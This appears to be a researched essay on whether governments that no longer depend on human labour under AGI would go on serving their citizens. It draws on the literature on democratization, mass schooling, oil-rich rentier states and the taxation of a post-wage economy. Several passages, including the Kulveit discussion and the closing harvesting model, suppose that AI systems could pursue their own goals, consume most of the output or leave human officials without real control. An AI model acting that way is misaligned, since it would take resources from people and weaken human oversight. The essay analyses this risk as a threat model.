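Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation depends on people being dangerous rather than economically useful, though in the past the two often went together. Belgian workers won a much wider male franchise in 1893 with a general strike, which works only if employers need the strikers' labor. Governments also relied on soldiers and police who might change sides, as members of France's National Guard did during the unrest of 1830 to 1832. Workers whom no one needed to employ could still riot, but their strikes would have no effect, and machine police would not change sides.

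The model also treats the vote as permanent once elites have granted it, which makes it a more reliable promise than money. If a later government could cancel elections at little risk, the vote would be as unreliable as the transfers it replaced.

### The middle class

An older tradition credits the middle class with democracy. In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), Seymour Martin Lipset compared countries and found that the more democratic ones were richer, more urban and better educated. He thought a large middle class moderates politics, because people with something to lose tend to reward moderate parties and reject extremists. Barrington Moore, whose *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966) focused on conflict between classes, wrote "No bourgeois, no democracy." He argued that democracy followed where an independent commercial class broke the power of landowners,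 as in England, and that fascism resulted where that class was weak and allied itself with landowners and the state, as in Germany and Japan.

Lipset's correlation between wealth and democracy has held up better as an explanation of why democracies survive than of why they begin. Adam Przeworski and colleagues, in *Democracy and Development* (2000), found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. An economy with AGI could be far richer than that. But most people in nearly all of those rich democracies earned their income by working, so the finding does not show whether wealth protects democracy when a few owners receive most of it.

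*Inequality and Democratization* (2014), by Ben Ansell and David Samuels, revises the middle-class argument by proposing that newly wealthy groups demanded a say in government because they feared the state would take their property. On this view, the main conflict was between a rising economic elite and an old political one, and the poor played a smaller part than Acemoglu and Robinson suppose. The two theories make different predictions about inequality. If elites resist democracy because they fear redistribution, high inequality should make them resist harder. Ansell and Samuels find that income inequality, which tends to grow when new industries create new fortunes, made democratization more likely, while unequal land ownership made it less likely.

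If paid work disappeared, owners of robots would still fear expropriation. Like the owners of cotton mills, they would want courts and a legislature that could restrain the government, but they would not need to share those protections widely. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave many middle-class people the vote but left about 87 percent of the voting-age population without it. Property owners' fear of expropriation can explain why a parliament controls a king, but it gives much less reason to expect votes for people who own nothing.

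Torben Iversen and David Soskice connect democracy more closely to work. In *Democracy and Prosperity* (2019), they argue that advanced firms depend on skilled people who live and work near one another, in places firms cannot easily leave. That dependence gives governments leverage over business and gives many voters a stake in advanced capitalism, through their own jobs or the jobs they hope their children will get. These voters therefore support parties that invest in education and research. As a result, democracy and advanced capitalism strengthen each other.

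This account of modern capitalism is among the most optimistic, and among the most likely to stop holding under AGI. A company whose expertise is in software can move that expertise between data centers, and parents who see no career ahead for their children have less reason to vote for policies that help the company. The state would keep some leverage because data centers need land and power, but ordinary voters would have to benefit from the bargain through something other than a job.

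### Schools before the vote

*The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan, 2021) found that most of the expansion of mass schooling took place under non-democratic governments. It used data on 109 countries over nearly 200 years to test the assumption that democracies gave their citizens mass schooling.

In 33 countries of Europe and Latin America, the central government first intervened in primary education an average of 107 years before the country became a democracy. Compulsory schooling laws came later but preceded democracy by about 52 years. Among all countries that became democratic, an average of 60 percent of children were in primary school two decades before the change, and 70 percent just before it.

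Earlier researchers compared enrollment before and after a country democratized, which led them to conclude that democracy expanded schooling. The same comparison in Paglayan's data shows an increase of about 30 percentage points. But enrollment was also rising at the time in countries that stayed autocratic. When Paglayan removes the trend shared by all countries, the estimate falls to minus 2.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Estimates using other definitions of democracy also make a large average effect unlikely.

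Voters had some influence on schooling. In about a quarter of democratizing countries, most children had no access to primary school before democracy, and democracy increased enrollment there on two of Paglayan's three measures. In the rest, the typical voter already had primary schooling, and democracy led to more secondary education. Elected governments seem to have provided what the majority lacked. They were less attentive to the minority of children still out of primary school.

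Autocrats educated the poor for several reasons. Left-wing dictatorships sometimes wanted to redistribute opportunity, and the Soviet Union in the 1930s and China in the 1950s wanted workers for state-led industrialization. But Paglayan finds that in nineteenth-century Europe and Latin America the main purpose was often social order. Officials hoped that children who learned to sit still, follow a timetable and respect the teacher would grow into adults who obeyed the law.

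Frederick II openly wanted to limit what peasants learned, because he worried that if they learned too much, they would rush off to the cities and want to become clerks. Galor and Moav quote a version of this remark as a sign that the elite knew education was more useful in towns than on farms. Paglayan's reading seems closer to what the king meant, since he wanted schools to keep rural children content to stay in their villages.

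Paglayan tested whether unrest led to schooling by looking at what happened after civil wars in 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015. Twelve of the wars took place under nondemocratic governments, in countries where an average of 20 percent of children had been in primary school. Within 20 years, enrollment was 11.2 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in countries without a civil war. Banking crises had no such effect, so governments were not just reforming schools after any shock. Twelve wars is a small sample, and Paglayan acknowledges that something else may have changed in the war-torn countries at the same time and that enrollment depends on parents as well as governments.

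In Chile, bills for a national school system failed in 1843 and 1849. In 1859, rebels in the northern mining province of Atacama outnumbered government forces at first and came close to destabilizing the state. After the government defeated them, President Manuel Montt told Congress that the masses' ignorance and bad habits had fed the disorder, and called for a system of common schools to correct them. Congress passed the law in 1860. Over the following decade, the primary enrollment rate rose from 12.3 to 19 percent.

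The government concentrated its new schools in Atacama and built far fewer in Coquimbo, a neighboring mining province where it had put down the rebellion easily. The needs of the mining industry are therefore unlikely to explain the new schools. The schools also don't appear to have been a concession to the rebels, who had wanted the Church out of state affairs. They were heavily Catholic and used a textbook that told children "if you are a subject, you must obey and behave well."

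Paglayan's argument is about what rulers intended, and leaves open whether schooling made people more obedient or better able to organize. Literate workers read radical newspapers as well as catechisms. But the argument does weaken the case for using enrollment to measure how much a government values its people's abilities. Paglayan reports a cross-country correlation of only 0.07 between average years of schooling and the share of students with satisfactory math skills.

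### What rulers needed from people

Paglayan's findings suggest that states educated children mainly for reasons other than making them productive. If productivity had been the main reason, schools should have spread with factories. Instead, schools came first in Prussia, Austria and much of Latin America, while industrial England lagged behind in schooling. A government could therefore have reasons to keep schools open after employers lost interest in their graduates, though not necessarily to teach the same things.

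In the other version, rulers invest in people when their own survival depends on how people behave. Prussia, France and Chile fit this. A state can need its population badly and respond with indoctrination, as these cases show, so dependence on people has never guaranteed good treatment. The cases also suggest that the investment lasts only while it is the best available means of control. In Paglayan's account, elites choose among force, concessions and schooling, and turn to schooling when they find force unreliable. Machines that never change sides would make force more reliable. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to give states unprecedented influence over culture and behavior, which might produce obedience faster than a decade of schooling.

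Schooling and the vote also have largely separate histories, so one could weaken while the other survived. Prussia had compulsory schooling for generations without democracy, and Britain had a parliament long before it had state schools. Most explanations for why governments extended the vote depend on a threat or a bargain, but once a democracy is working, the majority can demand schools, pensions or anything else it lacks, whether or not the economy needs its labor. Protecting the vote is therefore more important than protecting schooling.

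Ideas may have mattered as well as interests. Sociologists who study the spread of institutions argue that governments copied the Prussian school because it had become part of what a modern nation was supposed to have. In 1990, 140 countries signed a convention that commits them to free primary education. This explanation does not fully fit Chile, whose leaders had known the ideas for two decades before a civil war persuaded them to act. Still, a norm may last without another crisis even if it took one to establish it. People can keep an institution for different reasons than it was created for, and the theories in the table below mostly address creation.

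| Explanation | If workers were no longer needed, would schooling weaken? | Would voting rights weaken? |
|---|---|---|
| War and taxes (Tilly, Levi, Aghion and colleagues) | Yes, if machines also replaced soldiers | Yes, if the state could also raise revenue without broad cooperation |
| Mass conscription (Scheve and Stasavage) | No direct prediction; the theory concerns taxes on the rich | No direct prediction |
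| Industry's need for skills (Galor and Moav) | Yes, once machines were a better investment than skills | No direct prediction |
| Fear of revolt (Acemoglu and Robinson) | Only so far as schooling was a concession to the poor | Not while people could still threaten revolt; yes if machines could suppress them cheaply |
| A moderate or independent middle class (Lipset, Moore) | No clear prediction; Lipset treats education as a cause of democracy | Yes, unless people had another source of secure, independent income |
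| Fear of expropriation (Ansell and Samuels) | No direct prediction | Property owners would keep their protections; votes for people without property would be less secure |
| Skilled workforces (Iversen and Soskice) | Yes, because firms and parents would both gain less from it | Probably, because voters would lose their stake in advanced industry and the state some of its leverage |
| Social order (Paglayan) | Not while rulers feared unrest and had no better means of control | No direct prediction |
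| Spread of ideas | Not soon, since the norm does not depend on demand for workers | Not soon, if the same holds for democratic norms |

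## Whether governments that need people less serve them less

Rulers who built schools and widened the franchise were dealing with people they needed, feared, or both. Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AGI could remove the need and much of the fear, and that governments would then treat their citizens worse. The two arguments have enough in common to set out as one:

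1. Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages as the state's main income.
2. Machines replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders.
3. AI systems replace officials, who have some discretion in applying the law.
4. Governments look after people largely because they depend on them for money, force and administration.
5. Votes and legal rights cannot fully make up for the loss of that dependence.
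6. Governments that stop depending on people will therefore do less for them and pay less attention to what they want.

Steps 1 to 3 predict what machines will do. Steps 4 and 5 are claims about politics, and they are harder to defend.

### Money, force and paperwork

The journalist Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Corporate taxes would have to grow a great deal to replace them, since they brought in 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. *The Intelligence Curse* compares that share with the share of state revenue that comes from oil, which is about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine write that the problem has arrived when an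 ordinary country's reliance on corporate taxes starts to resemble these countries' reliance on oil.

That is a usable test, but a government that no longer depended on its people could still pass it. Suppose it replaced the income tax with a sales tax, and its citizens lived on a monthly payment from the state. Citizens would still pay most of the tax, but the government would only be taking back its own money, and it could get the same result by paying them less.

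The military part of the argument covers surveillance as well as soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let a state predict unrest and break it up before it puts any pressure on the government. A state that could reliably prevent revolution, the population's last resort, would have less to fear from ignoring people. Drago and Laine are less sure that the government would be safer. A coup would need fewer people's cooperation if machines did the fighting, but software could also restrict who may give the orders. The threat to a president might shift from protesters to whoever controls the software.

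Automated administration has the most mixed effects of the three changes. Officials use their discretion to spare a family from a senseless rule, but also to demand bribes. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could reduce petty corruption and crime and make public services more efficient. But they worry about control, because citizens can question a human official, while an AI system's reasons might be too complex for anyone to review without more AI. A government could therefore serve people better for years while becoming less answerable to them.

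This could happen without anyone planning it. States would automate their armies because rivals were doing so, and their offices because machines cost less than civil servants. Rulers would also have their own reason to automate, since AI systems that work as intended do not build rival power bases or resist on grounds of conscience.

The two works differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly fear rule by a small group of people who own or command the machines. Kulveit and colleagues think that even this group could lose control, because politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

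### Living on a government payment

If wages collapse, governments could tax the owners of AI and give the money to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. People who had lost their bargaining power as workers would then depend on the government's goodwill, when the government had less reason to show any.

Today a government that angers its taxpayers risks losing revenue, because it needs them to work and to declare what they earn. If citizens instead depended on state payments, the government would have the leverage. It could delay payments to a rebellious region or attach conditions to them. A worker fired for joining a protest can look for another job, but a citizen whose only income is a state payment has nowhere else to apply.

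A payment is only as secure as its recipients' power to punish a government that cuts it, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the franchise. Redistribution does not remove that power, and people with a secure income may have more time and money for politics than destitute people. The danger arises when people depend on the state and have only weak means of holding it to account. Giving people their own assets, or a share in a public fund, might make them less dependent, although a government can also confiscate assets.

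Drago and Laine add that states compete. The money for a universal basic income would come largely from AI companies, so a country that taxed them heavily might fall behind one that let them reinvest.

### States that live on oil

Several governments have replaced much of their tax revenue with oil money, though none has yet replaced its workers, soldiers and officials with machines. The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the theory in *The Rentier State* (1987). In Beblawi's definition, the income comes from foreigners, goes straight to the government, and is produced by only a few people. Luciani contrasted such "allocation" states, which hand out money from abroad, with "production" states, which have to tax what their own people make. He argued that a government that taxes people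 little faces weaker demands for a say in how it spends.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) sorts the possible explanations into three groups. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and crowd out independent organizations. It can also pay for repression. Finally, growth based on oil may never produce an educated, specialized workforce with the skills to bargain with elites. This last explanation is closest to the worry about AGI because it concerns what people can do for an economy, not just who pays taxes.

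Case studies offer some support. When Kuwait and Qatar found oil, their rulers became less accountable to the merchants who had financed them. In Jordan in the 1980s, foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell, and demands for representation grew. But Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little sign that taxation had ever led to demands for democracy in the Middle East. Harsh taxes had caused revolts there, but the revolts had not led to parliaments.

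To test the theory more widely, Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. The dependent variable was a democracy score from 0 to 10:

Regime = a + b₁ Oil + b₂ Minerals + b₃ log(Income) + b₄ Islam + b₅ OECD + b₆ Regime five years earlier + year effects

Oil and Minerals measure those exports as a percentage of GDP, Islam is the Muslim share of the population, and OECD marks that organization's long-standing members. Because the equation includes each country's earlier score, it mainly explains changes over five years. Ross estimated b₁ at −0.035. For a country whose oil exports equal 45 percent of GDP, as in Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995, that means a loss of about 1.5 points. Other minerals had an effect of similar size, but food and farm exports did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and its earnings mostly go to private sellers.

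Ross found less support for any single explanation. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and goods were more democratic, but accounting for this shrank the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. Accounting for government consumption shrank it by 7 percent, and for military spending by 6 percent. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, so people seem to react to a tax increase quickly or not at all. The result is also hard to apply to AI because Ross counted corporate taxes together with personal ones, so the equation would predict more democracy even if a government's taxes came from AI companies.

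### Comparing a country with itself

Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. A stricter method compares each country with itself over time, which removes any influence that stays constant, such as geography or colonial history. Ross tried this and reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant.

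The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built a 2011 study around the stricter comparison, using data from as far back as 1800. They plotted resource income and democracy for 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. In eight of them, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They also ran regressions on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, adjusting for each country's fixed characteristics and for worldwide trends. If anything, higher oil income went with more democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

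Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and raised two objections. One is that the graphs have no control group of countries without much oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without much oil moved toward democracy further and faster.

Andersen and Ross also argue that the relationship changed. Before 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person, and in 1949 only four did, so most of those two centuries provide almost no evidence about it. Until the 1970s, a few international companies also kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974.

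From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often when Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers. The difference also appears when they compare each country with itself over time. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. They think nationalization caused the change but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

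Later studies still disagree. Lall used statistical estimates to fill the gaps in Haber and Menaldo's data and found support for Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent's *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* tried several measures of democracy and several methods and found no robust long-run effect. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* points out that Indonesia and Mexico, both large producers, became democracies at the end of the last century. Ross's 2013 review of the field, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, makes a narrower claim than he did in 2001: petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption.

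The evidence supports that narrower claim better than the original one, though the effect is modest. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains only about 3 percent of the changes in democracy within the producing countries after 1984. They also cite studies in which oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. This partly supports step 4 of the argument, since governments with money of their own find it easier to go on refusing people a say. These findings are much weaker evidence that an established democracy would take the vote away.

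### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

A democracy score does not show whether a government looks after people's health or schooling. On that question, oil states differ enormously.

Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians are among the healthiest and best educated people in the world. Equatorial Guinea received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, but most of its people remained in abject poverty. In 2010, 109 of every thousand children born there died young, compared with an average of 89 in sub-Saharan Africa. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, write that President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage monopolized the resource income.

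The usual explanation is the institutions each country had before the oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden notes that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press. Obiang had already ruled Equatorial Guinea for more than 15 years when large-scale oil production began in the mid-1990s. The explanation also fits a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

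Norway was also much richer, and wealth alone might have protected it. Ross calculated that a country of 20 million people with an initial income of $800 per person would lose 0.93 points on the ten-point scale if it began to export $10 billion of oil a year. With an income of $8,000, it would lose only 0.16, because the same oil would make up a much smaller part of the economy. Norway's fuel exports were 13 percent of GDP in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait. Most Norwegians kept their jobs and went on paying taxes, so their government still needed them. Norway's experience shows that good institutions can manage a windfall, but not whether they would survive without a working population to support them.

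Oman complicates the explanation further. It had about as much resource income per person as Equatorial Guinea and was also poor and autocratic when Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970. Yet child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the rebellion Qaboos inherited in the province of Dhofar, arguing that rulers spend money on the population when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can always go back to repression, and that AI would make threats easier to spot. Oman's spending did outlast the rebellion by decades, which suggests that such spending can last longer than Drago and Laine expect. But if fear of revolt sustained the spending, machines that could prevent revolts would remove the reason for it.

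### How far AI resembles oil

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil because both need immense capital, are controlled by a few companies or states, and can earn money for their owners without employing many people. They expect AI to be worse because oil runs out, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and its people's skills, and because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil money on the military, and he fell in 1979 when his army stopped defending him.

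Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Oil states sell mostly to foreigners, whereas many customers of AI companies would be domestic, so those companies would lose business if the population became poor, at least while people did most of the buying. Oil fields belong to whoever controls the territory, but AI profits go first to private companies, which can move some operations abroad if taxes rise.

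Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took the profits from the oil companies. If AI worked the same way, the risk to democracy would grow as the state took more of the income from AI, which it would have to do to support people without wages. Leaving the money with the AI companies would be no safer, because, as Dorrell warns, a government dependent on a few technology firms might answer to them instead of to the public.

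The Gulf states also show that being useful does not guarantee good treatment. Citizens are only about a tenth of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and migrants do most of the work. The economy needs the citizens' work less, yet they receive generous benefits, while the migrants have few political rights. Citizenship and loyalty to the ruling families count for more there than work does. That is a problem for any version of step 4 that rests on economic usefulness alone.

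### When generosity is cheap

An AGI economy might be so rich that supporting everyone would cost its owners very little. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, so if output grew tenfold and the population stayed the same, providing today's average standard of living would take only about 7 percent of output. A government would need only slight concern for its citizens, or slight fear of voters, to pay that much.

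Drago and Laine list affluence among the reasons states came to care more about people, along with the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and the practical incentives they expect AI to remove. Pre-industrial states were too poor to help most of the needy, even if they wanted to. Drago and Laine also cite historical evidence that only war, revolution, state collapse and plague have reduced inequality by much. But a 7 percent payment would hardly reduce inequality, since the owners of AI could keep most of the rest.

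*The Intelligence Curse* has a better reply, which is that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. It gives the example of bronze weapons, which were so scarce that a small warrior elite could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and inequality fell. States adopted whichever arrangement won wars, whether or not it was good for people. A country that spent 7 percent of its output on people instead of more machines would grow a little more slowly than a ruthless rival, and over decades the gap could become large.

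Equatorial Guinea is a simpler counterexample. Its government could easily have afforded clinics and vaccines but did not provide enough of them. Lower costs make a government more likely to provide such services only if someone in power wants to provide them or has to.

### People who already do not work

Governments already spend heavily on people who will never work again. Retired people produce little that governments can tax, and armies don't recruit them, yet rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions. If governments cared only about how useful people are, we would expect pensions to be among the first things they cut.

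Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live in a society that still depends on human work. They earned their claims by paying in, and today's workers support the system partly because they expect to retire themselves. Pensioners' children also work, pay taxes and serve in the police. Nobody has seen how a state treats its pensioners when it does not need their children either.

That answer explains why pensions are popular, but popularity matters to a government because people vote. After AGI, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, so the majority in favor of generous payments should be larger than it is today. Support for people with severe disabilities, many of whom have never had a job, is even harder to explain by economic return. That support suggests that step 4 is too strong if it means that governments help only those they need. The argument requires only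 that help would become less secure once governments no longer needed the people receiving it.

### Whether votes would still bind

Much of the reassurance about pensions and the low cost of generosity therefore depends on elections, because a party that let most of the population go hungry ought to lose the next one.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but votes to matter less. Companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and politicians would choose among options that AI systems had prepared. This differs from politics today only in degree, since lobbyists and civil servants already shape what ministers see. Their case is weaker on basic income support, because voters can notice that a payment has stopped without understanding a complicated law.

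Voters might also act before they lose their other sources of power. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after striking for nearly five months, and how American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Strikes would lose their force after AGI, but political pressure might not. The US senator Josh Hawley has called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks, and a majority of voters could demand such a law even if no one wanted to hire them.

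The more serious threat to the vote is a government that loses an election and refuses to leave. Oil has not usually brought democracies to that point, but Venezuela became an autocracy after decades of democracy that oil money arguably financed. A president who ignores an election result today needs soldiers to guard the palace, officials to run the ministries and taxpayers to keep paying taxes, and any of them may refuse. With automated forces and revenue from a few companies, the same president would need far fewer people to cooperate. Step 5 is therefore more convincing for a government that is willing to break the law than for one that still expects to hand over power when it loses.

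## Paying for government when wages shrink

A government that wanted to keep serving its citizens after AGI would still need revenue. Rich countries now raise close to half of their tax revenue from taxes that fall mainly on wages. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), personal income tax made up 23.7 percent of tax revenue in the average member country in 2023, and social security contributions made up 25.5 percent. In the United States the figures were 40.0 and 23.5 percent. Adding the two figures overstates the share that comes from wages, because people also pay income tax on dividends, rents and capital gains.

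Countries differ widely in how much they rely on taxing income. Denmark gets 57 percent of its revenue from personal income tax. Chile gets 15 percent from income tax and social contributions together, and more than half from taxes on goods and services. A fall in wages would reduce Denmark's revenue first, but Chile's would fall too, because Chileans spend most of what they earn. The United States has no value-added tax (VAT) to fall back on. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites official estimates that the federal government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026.

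A moderate loss of jobs might not hurt the budget. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examined four scenarios for US federal debt over the next 30 years. In the harshest, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, the number of workers falls by 6 percent, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Debt ends up below official projections in all four scenarios, by 39 to 49 percent of GDP. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, the tax analysts Gordon and Patel point out that the gap is largest in the harshest scenario, though even there debt would climb from 101 percent of GDP today to about 126 percent.

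In the mildest scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 come from higher revenue. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this, because pensioners and public services would fall steadily behind the rest of the economy. An economy with 6 percent fewer workers is also still very far from one that no longer needs them.

### The most a tax on wages can raise

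Korinek and Lockwood calculate how much a government could raise from wages if it set the tax rate purely to bring in money. If α is the capital share, wages make up 1 − α of output, and a tax can't take more than that. It will take less, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. The elasticity of labor supply, ε, measures how much less. With ε = 0.5, a tax that takes half of people's pay reduces the amount they work by about 29 percent. As people work less, hourly pay rises somewhat, which makes up for part of the loss. The rate that raises the most money is

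τ = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))

and multiplying it by labor's share of output gives the ceiling on revenue:

R/Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| Capital share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue at that rate, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percent | 75 percent | 49 percent |
| 70 percent | 87 percent | 26 percent |
| 95 percent | 98 percent | 5 percent |

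US governments at all levels collect about 25 percent of output. Taxes on wages alone could not raise that much if the labor share fell below about 29 percent. The threshold is about 41 percent for the average OECD country, which collects 34 percent of output, and about 58 percent for Denmark.

Governments would be in trouble well before they reached these limits. In this model, a 75 percent tax on all wages would leave output more than a third smaller than with no wage tax. A more familiar rate of 30 percent would raise less than 9 percent of output if the labor share were 29 percent.

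A wage tax can raise no more than labor's share of output, but even a smaller share could be more money if output grew enough. If output grew tenfold while the labor share fell to 5 percent, a wage tax could still raise at most about twice what the US collects today. That would cover the government's current costs, but those costs would probably rise with output. Congress has kept most kinds of spending, apart from the large pension and health programs, roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, and the government would also have to support people whose wages had vanished.

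### Taxing spending instead

Korinek and Lockwood would move the main tax from wages to consumption in a post-labor economy, where people still consume most of the output. Their argument starts from a result known for decades in public finance, that a constant tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a tax on their wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth they already own. A consumption tax that adds a fraction c to prices is equivalent to a tax of c / (1 + c) on wages and initial wealth, so a 25 percent consumption tax corresponds to a 20 percent rate.

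Suppose someone earns $100, saves it until it doubles, and then spends it. With a 25 percent consumption tax, the $200 buys goods worth $160. With a 20 percent wage tax instead, this person saves $80, which doubles to the same $160. An heir who starts with $100 also ends up in the same position under either system, if the wage tax comes with an initial 20 percent tax on existing wealth. Neither system reduces the return on saving. A tax on the gain would, because only people who saved before spending would pay it.

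If wages disappear, a consumption tax becomes a tax on initial wealth alone, which makes it very useful in a post-labor economy. A government that openly took a fifth of everyone's wealth would frighten savers, who would wonder when it would do so again. A consumption tax reaches the same wealth gradually, as the owners spend it. In the extreme case of no human work, Korinek and Lockwood find that a government could bring everyone's consumption as close to equal as it liked by raising the tax and distributing the proceeds equally. No one proposes an unlimited sales tax, but the result shows that the main argument against high taxes today, that they discourage work, would no longer apply.

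A consumption tax would still have limits. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a rate of about 37.5 percent could replace every US tax, but a post-labor government might need much more. The harm from a tax tends to rise with the square of its rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples the harm. Some people would buy on the black market. Others would do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand, because the tax would apply to dishwashers but not to their own time. Korinek and Lockwood would respond by taxing different goods at different rates, which most economists now consider more trouble than it is worth. If evasion still limited the consumption tax, they would also tax the normal return, which is the return just high enough to make an investment worthwhile, even though this would discourage saving.

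A consumption tax also takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend nearly all of it. An equal payment to every household can reverse this. With a 25 percent tax and a $5,000 payment, a household that spends $20,000 on goods before tax pays no net tax, while one that spends $100,000 pays $20,000. But the payment has to be generous and secure, and the earlier arguments about governments that no longer need their people apply fully to it. Lockwood told Bloomberg that consumption taxes can also spare people below certain incomes, but acknowledged that such schemes have little political support.

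A consumption tax would raise new revenue only from spending out of private wealth, because people who live on state payments would just be returning some of that money. It could raise a lot if the owners of machines spent freely, but it would raise little if they reinvested nearly all of their income, at least until they or their heirs began to spend.

### Land, monopolies and lucky bets

An economic rent is income above what is needed to bring about an activity. The owner of an empty city plot earns economic rent because the land would exist no matter what anyone paid for it, so a government can tax the plot's value heavily without losing any land. Korinek and Lockwood add examples that might matter more in an AI economy, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets no one can copy. The same reasoning applies to monopoly profits. If a few AI companies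 earned far more than they needed to justify their investment, a tax on the excess could in principle approach 100 percent.

A cash-flow tax is one way to tax only the excess. It lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but not the interest on its loans. At a rate of 30 percent, a company that invests $100 gets $30 back from the state, so it puts in only $70. If the investment pays $110, the company keeps $77 after tax, which is still a 10 percent return on its $70. The state is in effect a partner with a 30 percent stake. On an ordinary project it earns only what its $30 would have earned elsewhere, but on a project that pays $200 it collects $60.

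This works only if the state also pays its share when a project fails, which governments are reluctant to do. It is also hard to tell a rent from a reward for risk. An AI developer that spends billions on a model and succeeds may look like a monopolist, but its investors put up the money knowing that most of its rivals would fail. Taxing successful developers as though success had been certain would discourage further investment. Even the supply of natural resources can grow, since higher prices encourage people to look for new deposits.

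Taxes on natural resources could not fund a government by themselves today. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell cites an estimate that natural resources earn at most about 5 percent of world income, and a tax on them cannot raise more than they earn. Taxes on monopoly profits might add much more, but nobody knows how large those profits would be, because competition between AI companies could eliminate them.

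### When AI systems absorb the output

A consumption tax depends on people consuming, but in an AGI-centered economy AI systems would absorb most of the output. This could happen if a few owners had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems pursued their own goals.

Korinek and Lockwood model this as a harvesting problem. A single AI entity owns all the capital and each year spends part of its resources on its own aims. The government cannot tax this spending, and people gain nothing from it. The government takes a fixed fraction of the rest for people to live on, and whatever remains becomes next year's capital. Taking a larger fraction gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow.

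In the simplest version, the best tax rate is

τ = 1 − β

where β is the weight people give to consumption a year from now compared with consumption today. With β = 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. Surprisingly, it does not depend on how productive the AI is. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer, so they need less from the present, and in this version the two effects cancel out.

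The 4 percent tax applies each year to the AI's capital plus that year's earnings, so the rate is not comparable with an income tax rate. If capital earns 20 percent a year after the AI's own spending, the tax takes about a quarter of the earnings. The rate also depends heavily on how strongly people prefer steady consumption. With a standard alternative value for that preference and the same 20 percent return, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11 percent, which would take nearly two thirds of the earnings. People would at first receive over two and a half times as much as under the 4 percent rate, but capital would grow faster under the lower rate, which would pay out more each year after about 14 years.

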